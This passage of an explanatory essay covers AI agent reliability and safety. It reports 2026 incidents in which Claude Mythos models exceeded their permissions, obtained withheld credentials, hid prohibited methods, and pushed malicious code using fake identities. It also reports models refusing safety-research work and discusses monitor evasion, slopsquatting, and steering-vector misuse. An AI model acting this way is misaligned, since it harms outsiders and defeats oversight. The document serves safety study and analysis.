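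The findings on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, but that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a separate survey, people rated more intelligent animals, people, organizations and AI models as less coherent.

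Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging $E$ answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts and the two invented systems illustrate. They caution that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can undo its first attempt and try again.

### What error incoherence leaves out

The paper drew heavy criticism on an online AI alignment forum, starting with the word "incoherence". A system that fails randomly once in a million attempts has an error incoherence of nearly 100%, though almost anyone would call it coherent. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error incoherence of zero. One of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion. The ratio compares errors across separate runs and does not measure whether the errors within one run fit together. In a revised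 blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues now write "error incoherence" and state that the ratio describes the composition of errors, not their frequency.

Greater task difficulty alone doesn't guarantee the result on reasoning length. If a system's random failure rate on pass-or-fail questions rises from 10% to 60%, its error incoherence falls from 90% to 40%. One commenter called the result trivial, since harder tasks obviously produce more random mistakes, but overlooked this effect.

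A better objection is that, on a given question, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answer choices, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out, so it shows a correlation but doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model's errors scatter.

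Critics also argued that the paper overstated its findings on model size, because incoherence stayed level or fell in most comparisons. A researcher replied that the relationship was clearly positive in two of the three settings. But those two, the survey of opinions and the small imitation networks, provide the least direct evidence about errors in language models. The revised post reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error incoherence, which describes the data fairly.

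The largest disagreement is about what these results imply for much more capable systems. Critics noted that a small model's consistent errors usually come from a lack of ability, not a wrong goal, so a decline in such errors is little evidence of whether a powerful system would have the right goal. They added that AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue objectives over long periods. The researcher answered that trends measured in small systems have often held in larger ones and are better guides than thought experiments. A more sympathetic commenter considered scattered failures weak evidence against a system skillfully pursuing a wrong goal, because such a system should fail the same way each time.

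Critics also worried that a deceptive model could look harmless while researchers measured it. The researcher replied that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. But the bias would show up only once the model acted on its goal in a test that measured the right thing. The CoinRun agent, for example, made no consistent error until researchers moved the coin.

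The revised post calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. It adds that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives in their tasks were essentially correct. They worry that when the objective is wrong, its bias will make up most of the remaining error as models become more capable. A model that is better at optimizing a flawed proxy would then fail more systematically.

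### Are repeated errors easier to fix?

One advantage of repeated errors is that they are easy to reproduce once found. Suppose one system always fails on a type of request that makes up one in 10,000 of all requests, while another fails at random once in 10,000 requests. Testers who sample requests at random need about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing either failure. After that, one rerun reproduces the repeated error, and one more shows whether a fix worked on that request. For the random error, each of those steps could take another 30,000 runs.

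A fix can also reach every copy of a model at once, whereas an employer whose staff all make different mistakes has to correct them one by one. Recurring errors can reveal their cause. Ron and colleagues kept finding the same few bugs in the programs they tested, which led them to the parts of the specification that needed clarifying.

But someone first has to recognize that the answer is wrong. Even a user who doesn't know the right answer can catch scattered errors by asking each question twice and checking whether the answers differ. The scattering system's answers differ on 18% of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong only 1.2% of the time. The repeating system gives the same answer both times, and 10% of its answers are wrong.

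Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask models about opposite claims, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept the pair share an error. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself, so this check misses the error. When the researchers trained readouts of the models' internal activity on both claims in each pair, the remaining errors were often of this kind. Training for consistency can therefore remove the contradictions that would have exposed an error.

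They also built detectors for shared errors, which are false claims that two models both accept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best detector scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar kinds. For now, the dependable way to find a repeated error is to compare answers with the truth, which is possible for arithmetic but much harder for legal advice or a long-term plan.

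How long an error takes to fix also matters. If a million copies of a model each receive the triggering request once a day, and the developer takes two days to notice and fix the problem, the model makes the same mistake two million times. The company can correct wrong refunds afterward, but if the model deleted records that had no backup, the fix protects only the records that remain.

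## Finishing the task or stopping safely

An agent that is about to delete the only copy of some records can prevent the loss by stopping. A test that measures only completion would count stopping against the agent's reliability. But stopping isn't always safe, since a half-finished task can also do damage.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth $B$, that carrying on causes harm of size $H$ with probability $p$, and that stopping costs $S$. On average, carrying on is better when

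$$B - pH > -S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{B + S}{H}.$$

Suppose an agent is deleting old files. Finishing the cleanup is worth $100, and a wrong deletion would cost $100,000. If stopping costs nothing, the agent should stop whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 0.1%. If stopping halfway would cost $900 in lost business, it should stop only if that chance is above 1%.

A safety constraint, in Leveson's sense of a limit on the acceptable ways of doing a job, replaces this calculation with a rule that the agent stops at the limit, however valuable the task is. The rule will sometimes forbid an action that the formula would allow, but it doesn't rely on the agent's own estimate of $p$, which can be badly wrong.

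### How persistence becomes hazardous

Developers want agents that keep going after the first error message, so they reward agents for finishing hard tasks. Suppose an agent in training is stuck, and its grader gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 for anything else, including a sensible decision to stop. A forbidden workaround that succeeds 5% of the time earns 0.05 points on average, while stopping earns nothing. If the grader also subtracts 2 points for each violation it detects, but detects only 1% of them, the workaround still earns 0.03 points on average, and training favors it over stopping.

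The developer could award 0.1 points for stopping. That would remove the incentive to cheat in this example, but if failed attempts earn nothing, it would also teach the agent to abandon honest attempts with less than a 10% chance of success. A grader that could distinguish justified stops from lazy ones would avoid the problem, but building one would require knowing which tasks the agent could have finished properly.

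Persistence also raises the risk because the agent tries more things. If each new approach has a 1% chance of being harmful, an agent that gives up after three approaches has a 3% chance of trying a harmful one, and an agent that tries fifty has a 39% chance. The real increase is probably steeper, because an agent that tries the acceptable approaches first will have only worse ones left. By then, the agent may treat a refused permission or a person's objection as another obstacle, like a missing file. People usually distinguish between "this doesn't work" and "you may not do this", but a grader that only checks whether the task is finished gives an agent no reason to make that distinction.

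Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied a related tendency, blind goal-directedness, in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*. They define it as a bias toward pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe, reliable or appropriate in context. To measure it in computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, they wrote 90 tasks of three kinds. In some, the context made an innocent-sounding request harmful. In others, the instructions were ambiguous and the agent had to make assumptions. The rest had contradictory or impossible goals, such as a request to make a computer more secure by turning off its protections.

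Nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, showed the bias in 80.8% of tasks on average. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time. Prompts that told agents to be more careful lowered the rate but left a substantial risk. Agents often focused on how to do something rather than whether to do it. Some recognized a problem in their reasoning and then acted anyway, and others treated the user's request as enough justification.

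Every task contained a reason to hesitate, so the 80.8% figure doesn't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The models tested are also more than a year old. But incidents in 2026 involved much stronger models, and some of those incidents happened during real work.

### The Claude Mythos Preview incidents

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model was preparing code for a user and published internal technical material on a public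 website, which the user did not want.

Several incidents involved explicit restrictions. Earlier versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and occasionally tried to get around obstacles after the surrounding software had warned them not to. When one version was blocked from starting a process with extra permissions, it acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to disguise what it was doing, but another automatic check stopped it.

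Some versions also hid what they had done. In one case, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method. It then worked on the problem separately instead of reporting this, and reasoned that its final answer should not be suspiciously accurate. Such concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

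Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the incidents were, at least loosely, attempts to solve the assigned task by unwanted means and not attempts to achieve a hidden goal. The concealment is the hardest part to reconcile with this view. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity during these episodes found representations associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. However, an agent that has learned to get credit for its answers has a reason to hide a method that would lose it that credit, so concealment doesn't require a separate goal. In one sandbox test, the model went beyond the user's request and posted details of its success on obscure public websites. Anthropic interprets this as an effort to demonstrate that success, which is plausible, but it fits the description of solving the assigned task only loosely.

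If Anthropic is right, the training that makes the model useful should also produce the behavior. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) offers some support, reporting that monitoring during training had shown the model escalating its access when it was blocked, and that Anthropic's checks had missed some flawed training environments. This resembles reward hacking, but in real work the shortcut can damage other people's property, not just a score.

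These incidents were severe because of what the newer model could do when it failed to stop. They do not show that it stopped less readily than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that even earlier versions of the newer model were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

An agent treated a human objection as an obstacle in a much more serious case in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had seven models attempt cybersecurity challenges that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to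 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's investigations found no resulting real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

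The test conditions explain part of this. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. UK AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still exceeded its limits.

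AISI then investigated the model's part in the incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarizes the study, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports it in full. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

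With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or at least prepared for further attacks, in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited the attack worked far better than evidence of harm, but Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

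Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid reasons than any other model in the comparison. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the agent continue the task. In terms of the formula, the agent had reasoned its estimate of $p$ down to almost zero. Many other runs contained no such estimate. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

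The researchers suspect that training favored models whose conclusions depend partly on whether those conclusions let them finish a task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* likewise names motivated reasoning as a cause, along with a willingness to take harmful actions.

### Why some models stopped

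To learn whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a record of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model did not go through with an attack, they looked for its main reason.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
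|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical. A more capable model with the same disposition would find more attacks practical. This may partly explain why attempts became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real environment.

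Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also recognized much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Either better training or better recognition of tests would produce the low rates in the table. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. The AISI researchers write that they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. The results do at least rule out a simple rule that stronger models are worse at stopping, because the later models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never attacked.

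### When stopping does harm

It isn't enough for an agent to stop whenever it is in doubt, as self-driving cars show. They have had fail-safe procedures for years, and those procedures have sometimes caused trouble.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, reported that the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. In its recall notice to federal regulators, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to get out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to collisions.

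The car had already abandoned its trip, and pulling over was its safety procedure. That would have been the right response to many minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the car had assessed its situation incorrectly, so it selected the wrong safe state and then carried out the maneuver competently.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

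A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, so nobody waits. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 30 minutes to reach the front. The cautious rule each car follows works well when only one car needs help, but it fails when a single event leaves the whole fleet needing help, just as an error shared by many banks does more damage than scattered errors.

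Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. In this case, a car that could more reliably cross intersections by itself when the traffic lights are out would also be safer for the city, if it judged well when to cross.

### Design choices and their costs

The most direct remedy is a constraint that overrides the task. Developers can put one in the agent's instructions, but Mythos 5 ignored a clear prohibition in three runs, so they should also enforce important constraints outside the model. One example is the additional automatic check that stopped an early version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, and it now requires evaluators to justify internet access. However, constraints also block legitimate work. AISI had opened the internet so that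 agents could download the tools they needed, and it wants its new controls to preserve as much realism as possible.

Constraints that a model learns in training can also make it refuse harmless requests. Such a refusal is an ordinary failure, because the system has not done what its specification requires. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones will refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it refuses, even though it handles 99% of all requests correctly.

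Needless refusals can reduce safety too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in such research. A lab that relied on those models would have been slower to learn how to make its systems safe.

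Anthropic notes that getting refusals right takes diverse and properly balanced examples of both refusing and complying. A model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can be both safer and more reliable, like the chemical plant with its third sensor. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, people succeeded in misusing Mythos Preview less than half as often as Opus 4.6, with no increase in needless refusals.

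Another choice is to define a safe state for each stage of a task, since the right way to stop changes as the work proceeds. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records and orders to a new computer system:

| Stage | Safe way to stop |
|---|---|
| Copying the records | Discard the partial copy and keep using the old system |
| Switching customers to the new system | Switch back, unless the new system has already taken orders |
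| Each system holds orders that the other lacks | Pause new orders, keep both sets of records and call a person |
| The old records are gone | Keep the new system running |

An agent that halted at the third stage could leave customers placing orders that nobody would fill. Designers have to plan in advance how the agent should stop at each stage, which takes a lot of work for a general-purpose agent that may receive almost any task. The plan also works only if the agent correctly identifies which stage it has reached. Cruise's software had different responses for different kinds of collision, but it misclassified the one that occurred.

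An agent can also pause and ask a person. This uses human judgment where the agent's is weakest, but every question takes time, and too many at once can cause problems, as the power cut in San Francisco showed. An agent also won't ask if it sees no reason for doubt. Mythos 5 often reasoned its doubts away or never raised any, so software outside the agent should decide which actions need approval. The agent also has to accept a refusal. In the AISI incident, a person objected, and the agent looked for ways around the objection.

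Since Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers, an easier check might be to have a separate copy of the model judge each risky action before the agent takes it. This would probably have caught many of the simulated attacks. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the longer Mythos 5 had worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. So a copy that reads the agent's account of events might inherit its mistakes. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its offline monitor, which reviews what an agent has done, would probably have missed one of the company's incidents because the agent's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

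Designers can reduce the need for good judgment by making actions reversible. If the agent in the cleanup example moved files to an archive for 30 days, a wrong deletion might cost 1,000 dollars to repair instead of 100,000. Assuming that stopping costs nothing, the agent could then proceed at any risk below 10%, instead of 0.1%, so it would interrupt people less and finish more tasks. The archive would improve both reliability and safety, but it would need extra storage, slow completion and risk keeping data that someone had a legal right to have erased.

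Not every action can be made reversible, and Anthropic urged the partners using Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The malicious code in the AISI incident did no damage because it was only a proposal, which the maintainer could reject. Nobody had a chance to reject the agent's messages to real people before it sent them, and the agent could not undo them by stopping afterward.

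## Predictable behavior that attackers can exploit

A predictable safety rule that makes a machine stop can also give strangers a way to stop it. If a delivery robot halts whenever something blocks its path, anyone who knows this can halt it with a cardboard box. The rule may still be worth having because it can keep the robot from running into people.

### Three senses of predictability

The Princeton metrics for AI agents call a system predictable if it can itself tell when it is likely to be wrong. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards agency, points out that an agent without this ability cannot pass the right cases to a person.

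A system is predictable to its users if they can foresee what it will do, including how it will fail. The same submission notes that nuclear engineers often prefer a system that fails in known ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. If an agent always fails at the same kinds of task, its users can do those tasks themselves.

A system is predictable to an adversary if someone who wants to cause harm can foresee what it will do. Adversaries mostly learn this as users do, by trying the product, so developers can rarely inform users without informing adversaries too. Whether the knowledge is dangerous depends on the behavior. Knowing that a bank's agent never moves money without a second signature doesn't help a thief, but if the agent always sends customers to a web address nobody owns, a thief who knows this can buy the address and receive those customers.

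### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that they install from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package, and installing one can run its code immediately.

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names, put malicious code in the package and wait for people to follow the model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

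The attack depends on the model repeating the same invented name. Suppose a model gives invented names to 100,000 people. Its error rate is the same whether the names are identical or all different, but an attacker who registers one name can reach all 100,000 people if they were given the same name, and only one person if each was given a different name.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured both the error rate and the repetition in *We Have a Package for You!* They gave 16 models thousands of programming requests, some taken from Stack Overflow questions and others written by a model from descriptions of popular packages, and obtained 576,000 code samples. They collected package names from the install commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. They then compared the names with complete lists of packages on PyPI and npm.

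Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The models generated 205,474 different names for nonexistent packages, and 81% of those names were each generated by only one model.

The researchers chose 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and only some of the time in the remaining 18%. An attacker can find the names that repeat just by asking the model common questions more than once.

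Reducing a model's randomness doesn't solve the problem. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature. Spracklen and colleagues found that lower temperatures produced fewer invented names but more predictable answers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that always choosing the most likely next word lowered the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%.

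Removing randomness from a model's answers could help attackers. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and a model with some randomness gives 250 of them an invented name, spread evenly over 50 names. An attacker who registers one of those names reaches five people. A model with no randomness gives all 1,000 people the same answer. If that answer contains an invented name, the attacker can reach all of them by registering that one name, even if the model invents fewer names across all questions.

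### Has anyone exploited the names?

An early demonstration suggested that the attack could work. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly inventing a package called "huggingface-cli". Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. That count can include downloads by automated systems, so it doesn't equal the number of potential victims, but it is high for a package name that models invented.

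In the most careful follow-up, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate was almost identical to that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study, although models had become far more capable since then. The models could not search a package registry, as agents often can, so the rates for agents may be lower.

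All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the names from the same public documents, which may refer to a package informally, and derived others by applying naming conventions too broadly. If so, a fix at one company would not remove the source of the error for the others. However, attackers can't register every shared name. Four belong to a reserved group that only its owner can add to, and PyPI blocks some names.

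Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which allowed a comparison between published and unpublished names. About 1% of the names in each group were registered (25 of 2,282 in all), with no sign that publication attracted registrations. However, the comparison was small and would have reliably detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

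At least one of those 25 packages contained malware. Churilov also found at least 23 names that models still recommended after the registries had removed malware published under them. So attackers have occasionally used such names, but these figures don't suggest that they are doing so on a large scale or show that they found the names by questioning a model.

Checking that a recommended package exists no longer protects users once an attacker has registered its name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 package recommendations from coding models that run on a user's own computer. About half of the names were already on PyPI and were flagged because their descriptions looked suspicious. An existence check would have passed all of these packages, although a suspicious description doesn't prove that a package is malicious.

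Better defenses make the model more reliable at naming real packages. In the test of eight models, giving them relevant package information cut the share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names as the model writes them. Both methods need a trustworthy package list that excludes attackers' packages.

Models can often recognize the package names they have invented, which also helps. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were real, three recognized their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. The models that invented the fewest packages also scored highest on a test of code quality, so in this case greater reliability at the task brings greater safety.

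### Passwords that look random

A password is useful only if other people can't predict it, but language models work by predicting likely text. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and received only 30 different passwords, one of which appeared 18 times.

Security engineers measure a password's strength in bits of entropy. If a character takes each possible value $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy is

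$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Each additional bit of entropy in a password roughly doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random 16-character password would have about 98 bits, but Irregular estimated that Claude's had about 27. An attacker with a stolen, scrambled copy of such a password to check guesses against could crack it in seconds on a standard computer. A 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits instead of more than 120.

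Even 27 bits is probably an overestimate, because Irregular added up the entropy of each character position separately, ignoring how the characters depend on one another. An attacker who knew that someone had used this model and this request could have guessed the password on the first try 36% of the time by choosing the most common one. Real users word their requests differently, which would make the attack harder.

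Raising the temperature to the highest setting Claude allows did not help much. Its most common password still appeared twice in ten tries, compared with all ten at the lowest setting. Password-strength checkers rated such passwords as excellent because they check for words and common human patterns, which these passwords lack.

People may not know that a model chose their password. Irregular found that coding agents sometimes made up a password while setting up a database, even though they could have run a standard random password generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but often did not when asked to "suggest" one.

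The agent can fix this by using the random generator every time. Attackers could then predict its procedure but not its passwords. Cryptographers have likewise long assumed that attackers know how a system works, so they keep only the key secret.

### Cars that always give way

People can also exploit an AI system's physical behavior. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to study crossings where a pedestrian and a car both want to go first. With a human driver, this resembles the game of chicken. Pedestrians usually expect the driver to stop, but many stay on the curb because they can't be sure. If self-driving cars are always cautious, that doubt disappears. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" and that the cars will be slow in city traffic.

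Suppose a pedestrian saves 10 cents' worth of time by stepping out immediately, and being hit would cost the equivalent of $1 million. If a human driver fails to stop once in a million times, stepping out costs $1 on average, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car fails to stop only once in 100 million times, the average cost is one cent, and the pedestrian steps out.

This assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive notes in its account of the model. If all cars look alike, the pedestrian in this example should keep waiting until about 91% of them are self-driving.

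The car mainly loses reliability at arriving on time. Collisions would be extremely rare, and Millard-Ball sees a possible benefit in neighborhoods that favor people on foot. But the same predictability would let a robber trap a passenger by standing in front of the car. The car could discourage such exploitation by occasionally not braking, but that would violate the safety constraint it is designed to follow. Fences, fines or a way to call for help would be better solutions.

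### Why guards randomize

Randomness is more useful in deciding where a defender looks than in deciding whether a machine hurts someone. Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 10 and 5, and an attacker will strike one of them. The guard stops any attack on the target where they are standing. The attacker knows the guard's habits but not where the guard will be during the attack.

If the guard spends a fraction $q$ of the time at the better target, an attack there costs $10(1-q)$ on average, and an attack on the other costs $5q$. The attacker chooses whichever is larger:

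$$L(q) = \max\{10(1-q),\ 5q\}.$$

| Time at the better target | Average loss there | Average loss at the other | Loss if the attacker chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Half | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The guard's best choice of $q$ makes the two attacks equally attractive. Setting $10(1-q) = 5q$ gives $q = 2/3$ and an average loss of about 3.3, a third less than the loss of 5 when the guard always stays at the better target.

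The timing has to be random. A fixed rotation of two days at the better target and one at the other divides the guard's time correctly, but an attacker who learns the rotation can wait for the third day and take the target worth 10, a bigger loss than if the guard had always stayed there.

Randomizing lowers the average loss but raises the worst-case loss. A guard who always stays at the more valuable target never loses more than 5, while a guard who randomizes sometimes loses 10. If losing the more valuable target would be catastrophic, the defender should guard it all the time and accept a higher average loss.

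Airports and security agencies have used this idea for years. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the usual model, in which a defender commits to a random schedule and an attacker observes its probabilities and chooses the best response. A system called ARMOR has applied this model at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) explains that ARMOR randomized the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. Later systems scheduled US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols.

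It is hard to know how much ARMOR helped, because attacks on airports are so rare. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they started using ARMOR, and that they kept using it for another ten years. The rise is encouraging, but other changes at the airport could have contributed to it.

The same reasoning applies to supervising AI agents. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and its supervisors have time to review 100. If they always review the first 100, an attacker who controls the agent can wait until after the 100th action. If they choose at random, each action has a 10% chance of review, and they have about an 88% chance of reviewing at least one action in a 20-action attack.

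### The AI alignment paradox

So far, attackers have exploited behavior that developers would be glad to remove. West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that attackers may also be able to exploit good behavior. West and Aydin suggest that the better developers align a model with people's intentions and values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to turn the model toward opposing values.

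One argument is that a model can't learn what is good without also learning what is bad. Alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model knows. An adversary may then be able to reverse the distinction without affecting the model's other abilities, much as changing a number's sign leaves its size the same.

They describe three ways of doing this. An adversary with access to a model's internal workings can change them directly. When a model processes a request $x$, its internal state is a long list of numbers, $v(x)$. Researchers have found that the states behind two contrasting kinds of answer often differ by roughly the same amount $c$, whatever the request:

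$$v^+(x) \approx v(x) + c.$$

Adding $c$ pushes the model toward one kind of answer, and subtracting it does the opposite. If alignment separates good answers from bad ones more clearly, $c$ captures the difference more accurately.

An adversary without such access can write prompts that push the model into playing a harmful character. West and Aydin cite work that found theoretical and experimental support for the idea that this is easier when the model has a sharper sense of good and bad.

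The adversary can also change a model's answers afterward, without modifying the model itself. A well-aligned model may refuse to turn a neutral news report into propaganda but agree to rewrite propaganda as a neutral report. The adversary can collect many pairs of propaganda and neutral rewrites, then use them to train a second model to turn neutral reports into propaganda. These training examples improve as the first model gets better at removing propaganda.

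West and Aydin call their paper an opinion article and ask other researchers to formalize and test its argument. Testing it would require comparing more and less aligned versions of the same model, which they do not do.

One reply is that models learn the difference between good and bad from ordinary text, before alignment training. A model trained on many novels and newspapers can already recognize cruelty. Alignment training may sharpen the distinction, but a model would still have it without that training, and an unaligned model may do harm even if no one tampers with it.

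The comparison also depends on whether one measures how easily an adversary can change a model or how much harmful help the model gives. Suppose a poorly aligned model carries out 60% of harmful requests, while a well-aligned one carries out 1%, or 70% after an adversary has tampered with it. The well-aligned model is much easier to change, as the paradox predicts. But a skilled adversary gains only 10 percentage points by using it instead of the poorly aligned one, and people without that skill get far less harmful help from it.

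Using a second model to edit answers afterward can change the slant of a news report, but it can't recover facts that the first model never gave. If the first model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the second would have to be able to produce the missing steps itself.

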